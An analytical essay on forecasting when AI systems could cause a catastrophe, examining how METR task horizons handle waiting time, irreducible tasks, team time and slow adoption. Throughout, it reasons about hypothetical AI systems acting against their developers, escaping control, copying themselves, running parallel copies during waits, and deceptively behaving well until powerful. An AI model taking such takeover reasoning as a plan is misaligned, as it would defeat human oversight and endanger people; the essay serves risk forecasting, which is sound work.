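# Waiting time in AI catastrophe scenarios and its effect on task horizons and forecast dates

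## How task horizons measure work, and what they leave out

Researchers try to forecast when artificial intelligence (AI) systems could cause a catastrophe without human help. One method is to estimate how many hours of skilled human work a catastrophe scenario requires, then extend the trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete until it reaches that number. This method suits steps that consist of work, such as writing a program, but it fits less well when a plan has to wait for something to happen elsewhere.

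Suppose an AI system acting against its developer's wishes needs to buy a large number of processors. A skilled person might take six hours to compare suppliers, write the order and arrange payment, and delivery might then take six months (both figures are illustrative). The six hours are *working time*, the hours a skilled person would spend actively working on a task. The six months are *waiting time*, when no amount of work can move the step forward. *Elapsed time* is the calendar time from the start of the task to its end, including both working and waiting, which here is slightly more than six months. To forecast a date, a forecaster has to decide which of these quantities to compare with the abilities of AI systems.

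### How METR measures a time horizon

The measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given success rate. That rate is 50% here unless stated otherwise.

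METR starts from a set of tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The original set had 170 tasks, which took people from about a second to 30 hours. One eight-hour task was to speed up a program that tests trading strategies. METR later enlarged the set to 228 tasks.

Skilled people then do the tasks while being timed. METR's testers had about five years of relevant experience on average. On most of the longer tasks they worked in the same software environment as the AI systems, and they earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other testers. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than the ordinary mean does. When a task has no usable human times, METR substitutes an expert's value. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen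 and Fithian, 2026) counts 29% of the 228 tasks in this group.

Each AI system attempts every task several times, and a scoring program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The time the AI system takes does not enter the calculation. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to the results:

probability of success = σ( β × (log *h* − log *t*) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

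Here *t* is the human time for the task, and *h* and β are numbers fitted separately for each AI system. When *t* equals *h*, the difference of the logarithms is zero and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than horizons at 50%. For a system with a 40-hour horizon, a factor of five would mean 80% success on eight-hour tasks. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the same system would succeed on 200-hour tasks about 20% of the time.

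Finally, METR plots each system's horizon against its release date. On a logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a straight line, and the slope gives the *doubling time*, the calendar time the longest measured horizon takes to double. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for systems released between 2019 and early 2025. Over those years, the horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

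METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon expresses how difficult a task is. A two-hour horizon does not mean that a system can run unattended for two hours, though readers often take it that way, and AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Another METR note describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labor that a system can replace with a 50% success rate. Because the labor must be serial, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task by METR's definition, since a thousand people could solve them side by side. This is a problem for any forecast that adds up all the labor in a scenario, and the next section discusses that objection.

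METR published its latest measurements on November 20, 2026, in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It needed a new set of tasks because it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the old one. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, though models were weaker at work that calls for judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January 2026, METR (2026) had calculated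 a somewhat longer doubling time of 130.8 days, or 4.3 months, for the period since 2023, and 196.5 days for the whole period.

The rate of growth is more certain than the horizon of any one system. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer, reanalyzed the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were systematically off by as much as individual testers differ from each other. The doubling time could also change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers, a possible bias that remains untested. Human times in the November set are mostly estimates, as Faisal notes, so "about a work week" is a rough figure.

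### From a horizon to a date

After *n* doublings, a horizon has grown by a factor of 2 to the power *n*. The number of doublings that separates the current horizon from a longer task is therefore the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between them, and multiplying by the doubling time turns it into calendar time:

capability date = today + doubling time × log2(working hours needed ÷ current horizon)

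The *capability date* is the date when AI systems can first do the work that a step or scenario requires. The *arrival date*, when the scenario would be complete, is the same only if nothing requires waiting.

A forecast published in November 2025 applies the formula. The forecaster defined a catastrophe as an event that kills 100 million people, or something worse, and considered only AI systems acting on their own, not people misusing them. Such an event would probably take many decades of skilled labor, or even centuries, but the forecaster used one work-year of 2,000 hours as a lower bound. The best systems then had a horizon of about two hours, so the horizon had to grow by a factor of about a thousand, or ten doublings. At one doubling every six months, that would take about five years, until late 2030.

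With current figures the gap is much smaller. Starting from a 40-hour work week, reaching 2,000 hours takes a 50-fold increase, or 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes 20 months, which moves the capability date to August 2028. The higher starting point and the faster doubling each account for about half of the change. If the doubling time had stayed at six months, the date would be in the autumn of 2029.

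Some inputs affect the result much more than others. The table starts from the current figures and changes one assumption at a time, counting from December 2026. The row for 80% success assumes that the fivefold ratio between the two horizons still holds.

| Assumption | Doublings needed | Months | Capability date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours of work, 40-hour horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | 5.6 | 20.3 | August 2028 |
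| Doubling every 4.3 months | 5.6 | 24.3 | December 2028 |
| 80% success, hence an 8-hour horizon | 8.0 | 28.7 | April 2029 |
| 200,000 hours of work (a century of labor) | 12.3 | 44.2 | August 2030 |

Nobody knows how many hours of work a catastrophe would take, but raising the estimate a hundredfold delays the capability date by only two years, because the date depends on the logarithm of the hours. The formula also assumes that each doubling of the task horizon takes about as long as the last. Nguyen and Fithian found that this kind of regularity breaks down for tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, which hardly become more difficult for AI systems as they get longer. Outside that range, the relation between length and difficulty is close to a straight line, though few tasks in their data are as long as those that matter for a catastrophe.

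Which hours a forecaster counts can matter more than the total. The hardware order above takes six hours of work, well within a 40-hour horizon, so its capability date has already passed. A forecaster who instead treated the full six months as working time would enter about 1,000 hours. The formula would then give a capability date of April 2028, even though current systems can probably do the actual work.

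When Kwa and colleagues forecast the arrival of systems with a one-month horizon, they defined a month as 167 working hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year. People cannot work around the clock, so counting every hour would have made the comparison with humans unfair. Using a calendar month of about 730 hours would have required roughly two more doublings of the horizon. They chose a month for two reasons. First, the AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that a system able to outperform most knowledgeable people given a month of working hours would necessarily exceed human performance at writing large applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. Second, new employees take roughly a month to settle in and begin to produce value, so a system with that horizon might pick up the background knowledge of a job as an employee does. The paper's central estimate for this milestone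 was mid-2029, while the current figures give July 2027. Both dates refer to a month of labor, so a system could reach the milestone without having shown that it can handle a plan that includes a month of waiting.

### What the tasks leave out

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. This makes the measurements possible but removes most of what causes waiting in ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues explain that in the original set, no task involved interaction with other autonomous agents, few required economical use of a scarce resource, and very few penalized a single mistake. The surroundings typically stayed the same unless the AI system acted on them. Waiting can neither help nor hurt in such a setting, because no delivery arrives and no one replies, changes their mind or notices what is going on.

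METR's task set also contained no tasks with several rounds of interaction with a person, although METR points out that most months-long human tasks require collaboration. It therefore sees no right answer to what a three-year horizon would mean. A system with that horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole job alone.

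There is some evidence on how much these omissions matter. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 features that make real work "messier", such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. A newer comparison suggests that horizons on real work are much shorter than METR's chart implies. The author and investor Ramez Naam, whose analysis Faisal reports, used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate horizons on real-world tasks at 80% success. He found horizons of about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, while extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. A gap of that size is a little over five doublings, so models would reach a given horizon on real work about a year and a half later than the chart implies, even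 if horizons on real work grew just as fast.

The measurements include some short waits, such as programmers waiting for programs to finish and machine-learning engineers waiting for training runs, in which a computer adjusts a model to its data. The clearest case is RE-Bench, the part of METR's set that consists of machine-learning research problems. Several of these require training runs, for instance to turn a small language model into a chatbot. METR gave human testers eight hours to get the best score they could. It then rated every task at eight hours and set the threshold for success at the average score of people who had spent seven to nine hours. Under a fixed limit, an hour spent watching a training run presumably counts the same as an hour spent writing code. On its *Specification* page, METR also asks people who propose new tasks to estimate the time and cost for a human to do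 the task, with no separate entry for waiting.

Strictly speaking, some of METR's human times are elapsed times for a single session. They are close to working times because sessions rarely include long waits. The approximation is good enough when a program takes 20 minutes to run, but it doesn't show how to measure a step that involves waiting half a year.

Catastrophe scenarios involve four main kinds of long wait. For some steps, people must come to trust an AI system, or someone acting for it, before they hand over access or authority. Other steps need money, which may have to build up from earnings or investments. Hardware has to be manufactured, shipped and installed. Most ordinarily, work stops until somebody answers a message or signs a form. Small delays like these add up in METR's own evaluations. In theory, the roughly 1,000 test runs for a new model need only about a day, but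 METR reports that the process typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because equipment fails and runs have to be restarted, and partly because several people must check the results before publication.

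## The view that waiting delays a catastrophe without making it harder

The simplest way to handle such delays is to leave them out of the length of a task and add them to the calendar afterwards. Suppose that one step of a plan takes two hours of work, mostly filling in an application, and that an office then takes six months to approve it (both figures are illustrative). Since METR measures time horizons in serial human labor, only the two hours count. On this view the step is a two-hour task followed by a delay. A system with a 40-hour horizon can probably do it already, and the wait affects only when the result arrives:

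arrival date = date the work starts + time spent working + waiting time

Some research on why AI systems fail at longer tasks fits this view. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal by the philosopher Toby Ord that each system has a constant *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that something ends the attempt. Ord counted time in minutes of human work, which leads to a simple formula:

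probability of success = 2^(−working time ÷ time horizon)

The calculation gives a 97% success rate for a two-hour step and a 40-hour horizon, and it does not include the six months of waiting. Ord concluded in 2026 that hazard rates probably fall as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* objects that a comparison across different tasks cannot establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Whether the hazard rate is constant or falling, the calculation leaves out waiting because of how it measures time. METR's tasks contain no long waits, so the data cannot show whether a six-month pause would lower the success rate.

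### Waiting in parallel

An AI agent needs very few resources while it waits. It usually consists of a language model and an ordinary program that passes the model information, carries out its commands and stores its files. During a wait, the program can save the agent's notes and stop calling the model until a reply arrives. Nobody has to pay a salary in the meantime, and a few pages of notes take up almost no storage.

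Copies of an agent can also wait at the same time. If a plan needs twelve approvals that each take six months, an applicant who handled them one at a time would need six years, while twelve copies would need six months. But a person could send off twelve short applications in a week, so copies help most when each wait also involves some work, such as answering an official's questions.

When any one of several approvals is enough, filing more applications can shorten the wait. How much depends on how waiting times vary. Suppose the average is six months. If an answer is equally likely to come on any day, however long the applicant has already waited, the first of ten independent answers arrives after 18 days on average. If each wait is equally likely to be any length between four and eight months, the first answer still takes about 4.4 months on average. If the law fixes the wait at six months,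 ten applications do not shorten it. Copies also cannot wait in parallel when one step must follow another, such as when an office issues a building permit only after an environmental review.

### Which hours count

Even after setting aside waiting time, a forecaster has to choose which hours of work to count. Nikola Jurkovic's *How likely is dangerous AI in the short term* (2025), the November 2025 forecast discussed above, used a full year of labor. A commenter on the post agreed that a catastrophe would take more than a year of labor but disputed that AI systems would need a one-year horizon to cause one. The commenter wrote that AI systems can already do tasks that would take people over a year, such as writing a billion words of fiction. (At 1,000 words an hour, that would take 500 work-years.) On this account, the relevant length is that of the longest *irreducible task*, meaning work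 that can't be split into shorter pieces and done separately or in parallel.

METR makes the same distinction, using a thousand mathematics problems and a search through ten million words as examples. Its typical long task, by contrast, is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before.

The commenter doubted that any irreducible task takes a year. They thought systems with reliable one-month horizons would probably face no limit from task length that people don't also face, and saw a small chance that one-week horizons would be enough. When asked, the commenter said "horizon" referred more to a system's true horizon than to METR's measurements, but found the claim fairly plausible for well-defined AI research too. The commenter also listed four obstacles to a catastrophe: programming skill, coherent planning,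 access to unmonitored computing power, and alignment, meaning whether a system's aims match its developers' intentions. They expected planning to depend most on task length.

On the current trend, a one-month standard brings the capability date forward by 13 months, from August 2028 to July 2027. If "reliable" means 80% success, both dates are about eight months later.

One way to test whether work is irreducible is to imagine a relay of skilled people, each of whom works on a project for a fixed number of hours, leaves notes and never returns. The irreducible length is the shortest shift that still lets them finish. Work is easy to hand over during a plain wait, and offices often take so long that the person who applied has moved on and a successor works from the file. It is less clear how easily work can be handed over when small pieces of it are scattered through the wait. Ten minutes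 of correspondence a week for six months adds up to a little over four hours, but each message may depend on all the earlier ones.

Splitting work also helps only if someone can check the pieces. By Ord's original formula, a system with a 40-hour horizon solves a one-hour problem 98.3% of the time, but it would solve a thousand in a row only about once in 30 million attempts. If it could recognize each failure and try that problem up to twice more, with independent results, it would have a 99.5% chance of solving all thousand. A system can retry a mathematics problem this way, but it might not get another chance after failing to deceive someone. The length of the longest irreducible task can therefore understate how capable a system has to be.

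### Dividing long projects

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) gives a reason to expect irreducible tasks to be fairly short, which is that longer tasks tend to be easier to divide among people. People can hardly divide a one-hour task, such as fixing one failing test, because every action depends on the ones before it. The parts of an eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, keep affecting each other, so one person probably still finishes it fastest. A month-long project divides quite well, and projects that take years nearly always have milestones and several people working in parallel.

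Cotra therefore suspects that most large software projects are collections of tasks a few weeks long. In the extreme case, systems that consistently completed 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents acting as managers and others doing the individual tasks. If the current trend continues, systems would reach 80-hour tasks in March 2027 at a 50% success rate and in December 2027 at 80%, the closer of the two to "consistently".

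Some evidence for this had appeared by early 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, yet AI agents had written a web browser and a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Cotra estimates that such projects would take a person weeks or months. However, they had unusually precise specifications, which a plan that depends on suppliers and officials would lack. In a footnote, Cotra calls Jurkovic's kind of argument much shakier than it had been less than four months earlier. Jurkovic's post had allowed that an AI that mastered one-week tasks might suddenly be able to do one-year tasks.

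Cotra does not expect the extreme case to hold fully. People on large projects benefit from a shared sense of the whole that written task lists miss, and dividing a six-month project so that workers without that sense could do it might itself take two months. That planning, about 330 working hours, could then be the longest irreducible task in the project, with a capability date of November 2027. It would also be largely judgment, and Faisal reports that no model met the bar on judgment-heavy work in METR's latest tests. But Cotra expects agents to keep far more detailed records than human teams do, because agents are cheaper and much more patient.

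*Where is my ten minute AGI*, a May 2025 essay from the research group Epoch AI, argues that many tasks of an hour or even ten minutes had not been automated partly because tasks in real jobs come in bundles and are hard to separate. Models have improved greatly since then, but a related difficulty applies to any plan whose steps involve the same people, because they remember earlier contacts and expect later ones to be consistent.

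### Measuring difficulty by team time

Cotra's colleague Tom Cunningham proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team needs, instead of the time one person needs alone. A footnote to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives his example, which is counting how often *Anna Karenina* mentions a horse. One reader might take ten hours, while 300 people with a page each could finish in a minute or two. Cotra writes that team time and solo time have been very similar for METR's tasks, which range from one second to perhaps 20 hours, but could soon diverge. If they did, horizons measured in solo time would grow faster than exponentially, because a modest increase in the team-time horizon would correspond to a much larger increase in the solo-time horizon.

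Solo time is already hard to define for tasks that take months. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* points out that people very rarely do months of software work without outside feedback, and that much of such work happens in teams.

Team time has a similar problem because it depends on team size. In the model in *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), adding people shortens a project at first, but eventually the need to coordinate lengthens it. For one project, the fastest team without AI has 100 members and takes 100 units of time. With AI agents ten times as capable as the baseline, the fastest team has 18 members and still takes 55 units. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) measured the gain from doing steps in parallel for AI agents that operate ordinary software through its screens. It compared the total number of steps with the number on the *critical path*, the chain of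 dependent steps that takes longest. Tasks that divided well had about 2.2 times as many steps in total as on the critical path, while serial tasks had only about 1.1 times as many.

Waits create a larger problem for team time. Suppose a company wants to open an automated weather station. An engineer first spends 40 hours on the design. A colleague then spends 40 hours on the permit application, while ten programmers each spend 120 hours on a separate part of the software. The permit arrives 26 weeks after the application. Installation takes another 40 hours and needs both the permit and the software. At 40 working hours a week, the team finishes after 29 weeks. One person working alone would need only 33 weeks, because most of the programming would fit into the wait.

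The table shows the capability dates that the formula gives for different lengths of this project, again assuming a 40-hour starting horizon and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Length entered | Working hours | Capability date |
|---|---|---|
| Total labor | 1,320 | June 2028 |
| Team time, including the permit (29 weeks) | 1,160 | May 2028 |
| Team time, work only (5 weeks) | 200 | August 2027 |
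| Longest irreducible task | 120 | May 2027 |

The wait for the permit makes up nine-tenths of the unadjusted team time, and hiring another hundred people would not shorten it. Counting the wait as difficulty delays the capability date by nine months, although waiting requires no skill from the team. Cunningham's proposal concerned software tasks, where long waits are uncommon. For other plans, a forecaster can correct the measure by counting only the work on the longest chain of dependent steps, which here is 200 hours. The irreducible task is even shorter because that standard also assumes clean handovers between design, programming and installation.

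The forecast arrival date should still include the wait for the permit. Agents that worked several times faster than people would save most of the three weeks of work around the permit but none of the 26-week wait. Applying early could keep much of the wait from delaying that date, however, since the permit could go through while AI systems were still becoming able to write the software.

The calendar time an individual spends on a task also includes both effort and waiting. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* notes that Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to traverse the Northwest Passage, and asks whether Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard in any coherent sense. Amundsen spent some of those three years waiting, because ice held his ship in harbor each winter. Subtracting the winters would make the comparison fairer but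 would not answer the essay's main objection, that tasks can be difficult in ways that have no common unit. For instance, persuading a hostile person may take only an hour of conversation and still be something nearly no one can do.

### What has to hold during the wait

A wait is a pure delay only if the agent resumes correctly when it ends. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates calendar time from the length of the equivalent human work, as this view does. But it calls a task long-horizon when the outcome materially depends on retaining information, keeping track of dependencies or recovering from problems across repeated interactions. An application that takes two hours to complete can meet that definition if the approval arrives six months later with conditions that refer to the original plan. The agent has to write its notes before it knows what the approving office will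 ask. A later section examines how well agents resume such work.

The view also assumes that nothing important changes during the wait. That is mostly true in METR's tests, but over six months a supplier can raise prices, a contact can leave, or a developer can withdraw the model that the agent runs on. AI would also improve. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the longest task horizon roughly triples in half a year. This would help the plan if a newer model took it over, but hurt it if defenders used the newer model first.

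The view also assumes that nobody can interfere during the wait. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* follows one run in which an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two changed anything outside the agent, which renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. Pausing the agent would undo neither change. Somebody could notice the new name or read the message on any day of a six-month wait, so the risk of discovery can grow with calendar time even if the agent makes no further errors. It can also grow with the number of copies, since ten copies waiting on ten applications would leave ten sets of traces.

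## The view that the outside world sets the pace

Several writers expect waits to take up most of a plan's schedule, which is when waits matter most to a forecast. In their view, people, institutions and physical processes move at their own speed, so an AI system that thinks much faster than a person might not finish much sooner.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued for this view in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium. He was responding to a scenario in which the first smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, needs a few more to work out how artificial proteins fold, orders materials from online laboratories and has advanced nanotechnology within days. Kelly used "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems. He argued that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading the existing literature,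 because it does not contain enough data, and that experiments on living things take days, months or years. He also argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A fast computer can speed up a simulation of a cell, but researchers still have to check the simulation against real cells.

Kelly accepted that AI would accelerate science. Since then, computation has largely solved one task in the scenario, predicting how proteins fold. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that does this, was trained on structures that laboratories had measured over decades. Kelly's argument therefore applies best to knowledge that nobody has collected yet. A catastrophe scenario may contain many such waits if it needs a new discovery, but almost none if it relies on existing knowledge.

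### What limits the returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks what would limit an AI that was smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields. He imagines millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. An air force that is short of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and Amodei looks for the shortages that would similarly limit the gains from more intelligence.

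He lists five factors. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells, hardware and people take time to respond, and experiments often have to follow one another. The second is missing data, as in particle physics. Third, some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Fourth, humans constrain progress through laws, habits and the behavior of governments. Fifth, physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

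Slow experiments, slow officials and missing data that someone can collect all create waiting time. Chaos and physical law can instead make a step impossible however long anyone waits, so a plan that depends on such a step has no arrival date.

Amodei expects these limits to hold intelligence back heavily at first, but he thinks AI will find ways around many of them over time, for instance by developing laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals. AI might also help improve the clinical trial system. He notes that regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, much faster than usual, and thinks about two months would have been enough. Even so, he believes a major project may have a minimum duration that no increase in intelligence can shorten.

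A commenter in an online discussion of Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* doubted that anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be avoided. Amodei's position is less rigid than the objection suggests. He predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years and is open to 1,000 years of progress in the same period, but he is very skeptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one.

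Those estimates make sense if each experiment has a fixed delay and many experiments can run side by side. Running more projects in parallel produces more discoveries per year but doesn't make any single project finish sooner. A catastrophe requires only one plan to succeed, so the duration of a single project matters more than the rate of discovery. Amodei's tenfold increase in that rate may therefore overstate how much faster one plan would go.

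### How much time faster work can save

A rule from computing, Amdahl's law, puts an upper limit on the saving. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computation leaves the time for the rest unchanged. The same reasoning works for a plan made up of work and waiting:

new elapsed time = old elapsed time × ( *w* + (1 − *w*) ÷ *s* )

Here *w* is the share of the original elapsed time spent waiting, and *s* is how many times faster the work becomes. If a project takes 100 days and 90 of them are waiting, doing the work ten times faster cuts the total to 91 days. Infinitely fast work would cut it to 90, a saving of 10%.

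| Share of a 100-day project spent waiting | Work 10 times faster | Work 100 times faster | Instant work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 days | 10.9 days | 10 days |
| 50% | 55 days | 50.5 days | 50 days |
| 90% | 91 days | 90.1 days | 90 days |

The weather station example in the previous section almost exactly matches the last row, since the permit accounts for 26 of the team's 29 weeks. Only waits on the critical path count toward *w*. If the software had taken longer than the permit, faster programming would have saved time until the permit became the bottleneck.

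By the same law, even if all the work becomes instant, a single line of research can match the tenfold speedup in Amodei's forecast only if waiting took up at most 10% of its original time. A project with more waiting than that would also need its waits to become shorter.

Shortening the waits would usually save more time than working faster. In a 100-day project with 90 days of waiting, halving the waits saves 45 days, while doing the work instantly saves 10. A capable system would have good reason to look for ways to shorten the waits, and the next section discusses the view that it would find them.

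### Why new technology spreads slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, apply a similar argument to the whole economy. The two Princeton computer scientists compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They separate several processes that people often treat as one:

- *Invention* is the development of new methods, such as large language models.
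- *Innovation* turns those methods into products and applications.
- *Adoption* is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product.
- *Diffusion* is the wider process by which use spreads, which may require changes to organizations, laws and social norms.

Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden advance in methods need not produce a sudden change in the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that this would hold even if progress in methods became arbitrarily fast.

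The main historical example for this view is electrification. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, productivity statistics showed little gain from electricity. Factory owners who just replaced a steam engine with electric power gained little. The large gains came after owners redesigned their factories around the production line, which also meant changing how they hired, trained and managed workers.

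Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. In earlier work they compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. The software company Epic built a more complex tool to predict sepsis. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, a clue that came too late to be useful.

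Waits can also slow the development of an ability. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers had to collect data on real roads and could safely expand testing only a little each round. If an AI system can learn some skill only through slow experience, waiting delays the capability date as well as the arrival date, which complicates the forecasting formula from the first section. METR's tasks run on computers and rarely involve such experience, so a trend based on them would probably miss the delay.

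Scott Alexander disputes the example in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of rapid AI progress. He notes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel. He concludes that the two decades reflect how much data current AI systems need, and he sees no reason why future systems should need as much. Teenagers start with about sixteen years of experience of the physical world, but the comparison still shows that a delay measured on one generation of AI may not apply to the next.

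### Control that has to be earned

Narayanan and Kapoor use the same account of adoption to argue against catastrophe. They write that an AI system will have to prove reliable in less critical settings before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and its makers would redesign it. A system that takes orders too literally would therefore fail long before it controlled anything important.

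If this view is right, any plan that depends on authority inside an organization has a long wait near its beginning. Suppose, for illustration, that organizations grant that authority only after a ten-year track record. If the record starts when the system becomes capable, a plan with a capability date of August 2028 would have an arrival date no earlier than August 2038. If the record starts now, with weaker models, and trust carries over from each model to the next, the earliest arrival date becomes December 2036. Either way, the length of the record matters more than the amount of work. Multiplying the hours of work by 100 delays the capability date by two years, while a five-year error in the time needed to earn trust moves the arrival date by about five years.

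The argument is weaker for a system that behaves well on purpose until it has enough power to do harm, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Such a system would pass the early tests, so the need for a track record would delay it but not stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception, and controls elsewhere, such as financial checks and safety rules, would provide further protection. Whether the early tests do more than delay a deceptive system depends on how well those methods work.

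The thesis that "AI is normal technology" is meant as a description of the present, a prediction, and a recommendation for how people should treat AI. Narayanan (2026) says in a conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that a future in which AI systems own and run companies would be dystopian even if the systems were aligned, and that preventing it will take hard work and policy. A forecaster can count only the prediction as a source of delay, because people may not follow the recommendation.

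### Plans that skip adoption

Most of the reasons for slow diffusion concern lawful use. A hospital has to test a diagnostic tool, train its staff and satisfy regulators before relying on it, but someone who wants to damage the hospital's computers does none of this.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, accept that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organizational adoption. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI really was normal. By their account, Thompson agreed with them that AI would affect jobs slowly but thought its dangers made it abnormal. Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on misuse on whether a given ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can withstand and recover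 from attacks.

This clarifies their earlier position more than it changes it. The 2025 essay had already placed the main defenses against misuse outside the AI model, in measures such as email filtering and tighter computer security. It proposed the same defenses against an AI agent that escapes its developer's control and copies itself. But the reply means that their forecast of decades for economic change is little help in estimating the date of a catastrophe. An AI system that had escaped, or had never needed anyone's permission, would be in much the same position as a human attacker.

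Hostile experiments would still take as long as lawful ones, and deliveries would still take time. Narayanan and Kapoor note that biological attacks depend on obtaining materials and equipment and on hands-on skill, and they recommend stronger screening at those points. The human constraints on Amodei's list hold most firmly for the systems least likely to attempt a catastrophe. He remarks that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people, and that an unaligned one raises the question of risk again.

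Slow adoption can even help an attacker, because the organizations that need to defend themselves also adopt new technology slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems that are currently under-defended, and they warn that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the most capable closed ones. They recall that early computer worms briefly upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites until better software and faster patching restored it. A plan that finished during such a period would benefit from the slow adoption their economic argument describes.

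Alexander makes a related objection about lawful users, arguing that the most aggressive adopters set the speed of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor look mainly at cautious ones. He considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important adopters. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own models, so little stops them from adopting a new one quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because much of the relevant information is secret. They may well be right about the average pace of adoption across the economy, but one powerful organization handing over control to AI early could be enough for a catastrophe.

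### Adoption and progress in 2025 and 2026

People have taken up AI quickly. Anthropic (2025) reported that 40% of US employees used AI at work, up from 20% two years earlier, and that the internet had taken around five years to reach a similar level. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that 80% of students at one selective college had adopted AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. It attributed the speed partly to students being able to use AI for free on devices they already owned.

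Narayanan and Kapoor object that such figures ignore how much people use the technology. They cite a study in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but AI assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The wider economy had also changed little by May 2026, when they cited Thompson's observation that growth was average and US unemployment was below 5%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that weak economic effects could mean either that organizations are slow to absorb AI or that the economy is in the early part of a "J-curve", in which productivity lags while firms reorganize and then rises.

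Progress in methods has been much faster. The longest measured time horizon has grown roughly twentyfold since early 2025, and Amodei later said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. This increase is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's account, which allows for rapid progress in methods, but it widens the gap between what AI systems can do and what organizations use them for. A plan that skips adoption could exploit that gap.

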